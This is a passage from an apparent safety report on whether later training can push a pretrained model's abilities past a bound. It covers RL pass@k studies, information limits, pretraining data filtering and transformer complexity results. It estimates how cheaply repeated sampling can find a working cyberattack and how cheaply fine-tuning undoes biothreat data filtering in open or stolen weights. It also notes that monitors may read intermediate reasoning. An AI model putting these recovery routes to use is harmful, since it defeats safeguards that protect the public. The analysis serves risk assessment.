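Choosing a margin would be much easier if later training could only bring out abilities that the pretrained model already had. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they made n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged the following over all problems:

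pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With k = 1, the measure is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. On those problems, pass@1 (the share solved in a single attempt) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems kept out of training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another comparison, the pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given many attempts. The reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

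Lucky guesses could explain some of the pretrained model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore filtered out problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind successes on the hardest of the rest. Five of the six clear cases included at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests. In one batch of programming problems, however, the starting model missed one of the 20 that the trained model solved. This exception hardly affects the general finding, but it would refute a strict bound unless the starting model would have solved that problem with more attempts.

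The GRPO formula suggests why there might be a ceiling. If every attempt at a problem fails, every r equals the mean and all the weights are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. But training on easier problems can lead to a first success on a harder one.

Several later experiments found gains of this kind. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that longer reinforcement learning gave models new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested the idea with full control over the training data. Its models had 100 million parameters, the same size as the model in the small run, and were pretrained on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just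 beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems didn't have this effect. These results could reconcile the two sides, since Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well.

The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning on partly pretrained models, found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it came directly after pretraining. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more frequent.

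Results for agents point the same way, though less clearly. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to build on another. It solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 after, solving five new questions but failing one it had solved before. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that search for information, which partly solved 37.2% of previously unsolved prompts after training.

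### When a score of zero is not zero

A developer cannot always rule out an ability by showing that the pretrained model never succeeds at it, and *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows why. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but had never seen a problem that combined the two. When tested on 150 such problems, with 64 attempts at each, no model solved any of them.

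Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning. Two stayed at zero, but the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, reached a pass@64 of 50%. According to the training logs, the difference arose because Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and a test of 9,600 attempts would show no successes more often than not.

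Training on a few solutions from a teacher can also help a model solve problems it previously failed in every attempt. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

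If Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning in general, a developer could sample the pretrained model heavily and treat the result as a limit on what reinforcement learning can elicit. The limit would be loose, since their model solved 67% of problems within 256 attempts but only 10% on the first. It would also come too late to decide whether to pretrain the model, and it wouldn't cover distillation, which Yue and colleagues agree can teach a model to solve new problems. If their critics are right, heavy sampling doesn't provide a limit, and a developer calculating a bound must also specify which tasks the model will practise and for how long.

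### The price of thousands of attempts

A correct ceiling offers little reassurance if users can reach it by sampling repeatedly. Suppose the model from the large run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a working attack on a computer system each time it tries. In 3,000 independent attempts, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can find the working attack by testing each attempt on a copy of the system.

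Making 3,000 attempts takes very little computation. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, all 3,000 take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the compute used for pretraining. An H100 running at half its peak speed would finish them in about three and a half hours.

Whether a model needs one attempt or thousands matters much more when its answers are hard to check. Someone with 3,000 recipes for a dangerous substance, only three of which work, would need laboratory tests to find those three. In such cases, a limit on the model's reliability could still support a safety argument, provided later training cannot push reliability past that limit.

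### Released and stolen weights

Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can monitor how customers use its model and stop risky improvements, so it needs a smaller margin. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't monitor use, stop improvements or recall the copies. E, the set of elicitation methods that a bound must cover, then includes every method that anyone invents for as long as copies exist.

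Hardware limits do little to prevent gains after pretraining. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in a year. That is 2% of the compute needed to repeat the large run, but fine-tuning in the review typically used less than 1% of pretraining compute. A thief with too little hardware to train such a model could therefore still improve a stolen copy.

Future methods are the hardest part of E to bound, because a developer can test only those that already exist. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on R1's answers, which made it a much stronger reasoner. Nobody testing Qwen2.5 at its release could have tested distillation from R1. New pretraining methods can't change weights that already exist, but distillation can pass on some of what those methods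 achieve in newer models. A margin for released weights therefore has to allow for distillation from future models, whose abilities nobody can measure yet.

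## Limits from information and training data

Information theory offers limits that hold for every method, unlike limits based on compute or loss, which can fail whenever somebody finds a better method. A model can't store more information than fits in its weights, and training can't teach it more than the training signal contains. These limits rule out a dangerous ability only if it needs a lot of information, and many dangerous abilities probably don't.

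### How much a model can store

A file of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can't hold more than n bits of information, whatever the encoding. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. The weights from the small run therefore hold at most 200 megabytes, and those from the large run at most 200 gigabytes. Trained models use only part of this capacity, and two groups have measured how much.

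Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer were chosen at random from lists of known length, so the exact amount of information was known. Specifying one of 200 cities, for example, takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and all five details take about 47 bits. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it had appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of the one in the small run could hold the details of roughly four million people.

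Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead, which contain no patterns to learn. They counted a string as memorised to the extent that having the model makes the string cheaper to write down:

memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it

The amount each model memorized rose with the size of its training dataset until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

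The two results differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, while Morris and colleagues counted anything that helps with compression. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

| | Bits per parameter | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 12.5 MB | 12.5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 25 MB | 25 GB |
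| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 45 MB | 45 GB |
| Everything that fits in 16-bit weights | 16 | 200 MB | 200 GB |

Only the last row is a bound. The others show how much models store with current training methods, and a better method might let them store more. The figures for the large run are also a long extrapolation, since the largest model for which Morris and colleagues list a capacity had about 7 million parameters.

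Even the small run has plenty of room for dangerous text. A 500-page technical manual has about 250,000 words, or 1.5 megabytes of plain text, which is a thirtieth of 45 megabytes. Ordinary compression would shrink it to less than half a megabyte.

Learning the manual would take repetition as well as space. A thousand readings come to about 330 million tokens, a sixth of the small run's data. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored 20 times less about useful facts they had seen 100 times, but only 1.3 times less about facts they had seen 1,000 times. A model trained in a small run on ordinary web text might therefore never learn a manual that appears there once or twice. But R, the set of allowed training recipes, may include a dataset chosen to teach the manual.

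Limited storage does rule out some abilities. The large run has a measured capacity of 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits for 10¹³ tokens, or about 0.04 bits per token, so the model can't recite all its training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, ten times as many as the large run has. It is hard to think of a dangerous ability that requires memorising anywhere near this much.

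Skills can take up even less room than facts. The rules of multiplication fit into a few lines of code, which can compute more products than any table could hold. Limited storage may also lead a model to learn general skills. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those details with reusable patterns.

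A bound based on storage would need a lower limit on the number of bits that an ability requires. The length of a manual that teaches the ability gives only an upper limit, because a shorter text might teach it equally well. Similarly, a successful training run gives only an upper limit on C*.

### How much a reward can teach

Every token carries some information in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the result passed. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, derives a limit on how much a model can learn from this pass-or-fail signal.

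The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. The model writes an attempt, and the training program calculates S, the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. It then multiplies S by a number that depends on the reward, such as GRPO's A_i. Because the model wrote the attempt itself, S contains nothing new about which attempts the trainer wants. That information comes only from the reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

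H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is never more than one.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Most information in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 125 kilobytes |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 59 kilobytes |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 10 kilobytes |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1.4 kilobytes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit is the same for a model of any size. It also applies when GRPO compares several attempts, because the training program calculates all the weights in a group from the same passes and failures.

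If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to hold what it learns. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Each attempt yields at most one bit, for a total of at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest LoRA add-on, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion.

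DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If each attempt supplied at most one bit of information, the model received at most about 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes.

Pretraining conveys far more information than reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, that is about 3 bits of weights per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would be about a third of a bit per token, but the total would still be almost 700,000 times what R1-Zero could have learned from its rewards.

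### Why a few bits can change so much

The large gains from reinforcement learning are consistent with this bound, because selecting a behaviour that a model can already produce takes very little information. Turning a behaviour with probability p into the model's usual behaviour takes about log₂(1/p) bits. If a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, using a method that works, singling out that method takes about 10 bits. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts takes only about 20 bits to select. Similarly, a catalogue number can identify one book among millions without containing any of its text.

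A million bits would be enough for 50,000 separate choices of 20 bits each. A single choice, such as checking its own work, can also help the model with many problems. The reward bound therefore rules out very little when the model has already learned the components of a dangerous ability in pretraining.

The bound is more useful for information the model can't work out. A million pass-or-fail attempts can't teach a model a megabyte of unpredictable measurements. Guessing is also a slow way to learn facts. If the missing fact is a code with a million possible values, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and a million guesses yield only about 21 bits in total. But the few facts missing from a recipe might fit on half a page, so a developer would have to know exactly what the pretrained model lacks to apply the bound.

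Thinking Machines warns that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A method that trains the model to predict what happens in its environment could extract much more from each attempt. Even with policy gradients, a reward with 1,024 possible scores can carry 10 bits. The limit also doesn't count information the model gets from tools. An agent may read pages of documentation during an attempt, and if training reinforces an attempt in which the agent repeats what it read, the model may absorb facts that didn't come from the reward.

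The bound does not apply to distillation, because the student learns from every token the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text carries about 1 bit per token. At that rate, if DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they would provide up to 4 billion bits, about 750 times as many as R1-Zero's rewards did.

### Can a model know what it never saw?

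Training data can limit a model through its quantity, which is why some forecasters expected progress to slow when text ran out. It can also limit a model through its content. If no training document contains a dangerous fact, perhaps the model can't know it. In its strict form, this argument is a theorem called the data processing inequality:

I(K; θ) ≤ I(K; D)

K is the secret, D is everything that went into training, and θ is the trained weights. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable contains about another. By the theorem, the weights can't contain more information about the secret than the data did. If D contains no information about K, the model doesn't either, regardless of its size, its learning algorithm or the compute used to train it.

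For example, a model that has never come across a particular password of 20 random letters can only guess it, with a chance of about one in 2 × 10²⁸ of being right. Facts about nature are different because they are connected with one another. General theory and measurements of related substances reveal something about how a particular substance behaves, even if no document describes it. I(K; D) is then greater than zero, and since nobody knows how to calculate it for a real subject, the theorem still holds but no longer rules anything out.

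Developers therefore rely on experiments in which they remove text about a subject and test what the model knows afterwards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists such filtering among five kinds of safeguard now in use. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered the data for an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Companies rarely explain what they removed or how well it worked, so most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller models.

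### What filtering achieves

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2 × 10²² FLOP per model. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

The filter first searched each document for words from a list of technical terms. About 91% of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and were kept. The stricter version removed all the rest. In the other version, a small language model checked the flagged documents again in the last stage of training, so fewer harmless ones were lost. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

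The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many of the answers are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. The team removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also tried a version in which the model rates each answer separately. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

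The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. That is a large improvement over methods that suppress knowledge after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models had read in pretraining. The team concedes that this isn't much, and suggests that good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. Making the WMDP questions and datasets, for example, cost more than $200,000.

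*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues chose a filter setting that left scores on ordinary science, code and prose intact, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. That may explain part of the difference in results, though the models and tests also differed.

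Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how filtering works as models grow, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in compute. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

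This factor comes close to what a bounding calculation needs. If it applied to the large run, the model would predict text on the filtered subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is far less than the large run's compute, but still 700 times the small run's. Like any average loss, the factor may also hide parts of the subject that the model predicts much better than the rest.

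In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap widened with model size.

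The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered models improved too. On one test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did. A filtered model can therefore still reach a capability threshold if it is large enough.

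### Ways around a filter

Filters make mistakes, and even a small error rate leaves a lot of unwanted text in a large dataset. In the earlier invented example, one token in 100,000 concerned a certain kind of laboratory work, which came to 100 million tokens in the large run. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves a million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 words, or the length of three long manuals.

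In the small run, the same filter would leave only about 200 tokens. People could even check the small run's data by reading it. At 250 words a minute, reading its 2 billion tokens would take about 50 working years, which is expensive but possible. Reading the large run's data would take 250,000 working years. An argument from excluded data is therefore much easier to defend for a small run.

Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional snippets in the English documents OpenAI trained it on. A filter's developers may also not notice what it missed. One of Chen and colleagues' classifiers was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but adding it as a second check made the filter worse, and the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly.

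Even if a filter removed every explicit statement of certain facts from the training data, a model could still infer some of them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed city that appeared only as a code number. No document identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

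Such inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. This is somewhat reassuring about the small run but says little about the large one, because the ability may improve with scale. Filtering can't easily prevent such inference, because each distance is harmless on its own. To remove everything from which a model could infer a fact, a developer would first have to know every way to infer it.

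A user can also supply the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts how a model processes chosen topics, made them much worse at using such text. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

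If the text is easy to find, a person could read it directly, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may then add little. The more worrying case is someone who has the text but can't understand or apply it without help. Excluding facts from training doesn't limit how well a model can explain facts it is given. An argument from excluded data would therefore have to leave web search and long documents out of E, the set of elicitation methods. A company might manage this for a narrow product, but not for a general assistant.

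Fine-tuning puts the missing information back into the weights. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance by training on the removed proteins, which cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that leaving out viruses that infect human cells also weakened Evo 2, the DNA model discussed earlier, on human viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, though this recovery carried over less well to more distantly related viruses.

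Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover what filtering had removed, both in total and as a share of the training data. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. Neither result comes from a frontier model, so nobody can yet say how much data it would take to undo filtering at that scale.

For open-weight models, filtering the training data makes a dangerous ability harder to obtain but doesn't rule it out. O'Brien has since warned on LessWrong that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

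### Facts and general skills

Filtering works best when an ability depends on specific facts that appear in few documents, because leaving out those documents removes little else that the model would learn. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filter succeeded where attempts to filter out toxic language had not. A model can be rude without any specialised knowledge, and models trained on less toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

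General skills are much harder to exclude, because models learn them from material that developers want to keep. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of programming, which is very valuable but also helps with cyberattacks. A developer could remove hacking guides and descriptions of known attacks, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs work and fail. Programmers need that same understanding to repair the security flaws that attackers exploit. To rule out hacking by excluding data, a developer would have to leave out nearly all code, which would make the model useless for programming.

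## Limits from computational complexity

Even a model that has all the relevant facts must compute the answer, and some answers take a lot of computation. Computational complexity theory studies how the computation a problem requires grows with the size of the input. Some of its theorems have the generality a bound needs, because they hold for every possible program, including those nobody has written yet. Researchers have used the theory to argue that transformers can't carry out certain computations and that no training method could learn human-like intelligence from data. Others have tried to show that particular tasks are too hard for any computer.

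### One pass through a transformer

To produce one token, a transformer passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 100 in a large model. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input adds computation but no sequential steps. A problem that needs a long series of steps, each depending on the last, may therefore be too much for a single pass.

Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under the following conditions, with one circuit for each input length n:

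- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve problems outside TC⁰ in one pass. They assumed that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. This assumption is generous, since the precision of real models doesn't grow with the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for precision far beyond what is used in practice.

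The theorem rules out a problem only if that problem lies outside TC⁰, and few proofs of this exist. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length. Most researchers believe it is. If they are right, a single pass can't exactly solve every system of linear equations or work out everything that follows from a set of if-then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their limits apply only once the input is long enough, and that a model may easily solve the same problems when the input is short.

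### Composing permutations

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody reads out n instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is one of the 120 permutations of five objects. The task is to say where the cups end up. A person would track the current arrangement and apply the instructions in order. This takes n steps but very little memory, because seven bits are enough to record any of the 120 arrangements.

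A computer can work faster in parallel by combining neighbouring permutations in pairs, then repeating the process on the resulting list, which is half as long. A thousand permutations take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the list, but a model has a fixed number of layers, so with this method a long enough list will need more layers than the model has. A table listing the answer for every possible list would need few layers, but for a thousand permutations it would have 120¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Researchers widely conjecture that no circuit in TC⁰ can do the task for lists of every length.

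The theorem still allows a real model to handle very long inputs before it must fail. If one round of pairing took five layers, a model with 100 layers could combine about a million permutations in one pass, as many as the longest context windows now hold.

Training may not find such a method. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task and two others that seem to require sequential work. The models that answered without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed. Limited depth is therefore an obstacle in practice well before the theorem applies.

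### How much depends on the assumptions

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved limits on much simpler tasks, including parity (determining whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones) and checking that two kinds of bracket are correctly nested. Parity also featured in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simpler networks.

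Hahn's main proof concerns hard attention, in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. The proof sets a small share of the input symbols to values that draw attention to those symbols and away from nearly all the others. The output then depends on a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. Flipping a bit that the output doesn't depend on still changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

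Actual language models use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. Hahn's result for soft attention needs extra assumptions about smoothness. With log n bits of precision, parity is in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough to learn it. But they also showed that if precision stays constant as the input grows, a single pass can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that has no majority gates and doesn't include parity. The same task can therefore be impossible or easy depending on how a theorist models attention and rounding. A developer who wanted to use such a theorem would have to show that its assumptions describe the planned model.

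In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) looked for a limit closer to ordinary use. They studied whether a transformer can combine two facts from its prompt. The prompt lists each person's mother, then each mother's profession, and ends with the question "What is the profession of John's mother?"

Within a single layer, the position that holds the question must collect information about professions before it knows who John's mother is. To be sure of answering correctly, it has to collect the whole list. If there are n people and n possible professions, the list contains n log₂ n bits. A layer has H attention heads, and each can pass on d numbers, plus one for scaling, at a precision of p bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes if

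n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n), averaged over all possible lists and questions.

"On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture" proves that a single attention layer can't reliably answer questions that combine two facts from the prompt, such as who someone's maternal grandfather is, when the prompt lists too many people. GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer, each producing 128 numbers plus one used for normalization. At 16 bits per number, one such layer can pass on about 198,000 bits, which is enough for a list of roughly 14,400 people. With 20,000 people, the layer would get at least 10% of the questions wrong. Unlike the TC⁰ results, this bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

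But GPT-3 had 96 layers, so one layer could find John's mother and a later one could look up her profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to models with L layers by treating each layer as a round of communication, and proves that a longer chain of compositions is hard for them. The proof only works if the chain grows with the number of layers, and few dangerous tasks require following a chain that long without writing down intermediate results.

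### Writing the steps down

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cups example, the model can write down the arrangement after each instruction, so each pass only has to combine one arrangement with one instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output.

The power of such a model depends on how many steps it may write. The table follows the results Kolaitis and Sengupta collected, for precision of about log n bits.

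| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Tasks such as composing permutations, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The result for P comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To continue, the transformer has to know which symbol is now under the head, and it can find out as follows:

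1. Add up all the earlier moves to work out the head's position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.
3. Read off the symbol written at that step.

In this way, t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of the machine. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits: with T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their experiments, models with only a few layers could also solve the tasks they had failed when answering directly, once they wrote out the steps.

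These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a slightly idealised form of attention. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation to be practical. These caveats matter for showing that a model is capable, but a bound has to show that it is not. Once E, the set of allowed elicitation methods, includes written reasoning, no theorem about TC⁰ can exclude a problem in P. Reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens, so E could leave out written reasoning only for a very restricted product.

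The limit on a single pass may be more useful for monitoring than for ruling out capabilities. If a dangerous plan requires more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to put some of the intermediate results into tokens, where a monitor might be able to read them. This wouldn't show that the model lacks the ability to produce the plan.

### Counting operations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) try to draw a more general conclusion from the amount of arithmetic a model performs. They estimate that a model performs about N²d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is how many numbers represent each token. They conclude that if a prompt of length N contains a task of size n (smaller than N) that takes n³ operations or more, a language model or an agent based on one will inevitably give wrong answers. They apply the same reasoning to agents that check another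 agent's work.

Sikka and Sikka are right that a forward pass can't carry out a calculation that needs more operations than the pass contains. But they miscalculate how many operations are available, and most of their examples need fewer than they suppose.

They report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model always performs about 109 billion operations on an input of 17 tokens. This matches the rule of two operations per parameter per token (2 × 3.2 billion × 17 ≈ 109 billion). The formula N²d, with N = 17 and d = 3,072, gives fewer than a million. For inputs this short, nearly all the computation depends on the size of the model and grows in proportion to N.

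One task Sikka and Sikka consider impossible is counting the strings of length k that can be made from n tokens. The count is nᵏ, although listing the strings would take exponential time. Another is multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method, which takes n³ multiplications. The two matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that spells them out has at least 2n² tokens. By their own formula, the budget is then at least 4n⁴d, which is more than n³.

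The paper's example of checking is the travelling salesperson problem: given a route through 20 cities, show that no route is shorter. By the paper's count, there are about 10¹⁷ routes. A standard method from the 1960s avoids comparing whole routes by storing the best way to visit each subset of the cities. It needs on the order of n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 400 million for 20, which a laptop can do in seconds. A model could write the program in a few hundred tokens.

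Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each pass is still limited and the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many complex tasks. The limit on each pass doesn't matter much when later passes can build on earlier ones, as the results on written steps show. Their argument about the number of tokens is stronger. A model the size of the one in the large run performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning contain about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is a firm limit on what the model can calculate by itself with that many tokens. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that can run programs on another computer, and Sikka and Sikka concede that combined systems can do more than a single model.

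Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a more careful argument about depth in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. A program that searches a tree of possibilities and backtracks from dead ends must remember where to return to. They assume that a model's number of layers limits how deep a tree it can handle in one pass, and from this they derive a minimum error rate for deeper trees. Widening the model doesn't remove this minimum, but adding enough layers does.

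Researchers trained 54 transformers to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Doubling the width at the same depth changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point. All 54 models stayed below the theoretical ceiling, but this is only weak evidence for the ceiling because the researchers had fitted it to those same models. A user can get around the limit by splitting a task into separate model calls. In a further experiment, eight open-weight language models had to carry out tool calls nested eight levels deep, and their accuracy ranged from 1% to 15%. When the researchers gave each level its own model call, accuracy rose to between 43% and 99%.

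### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

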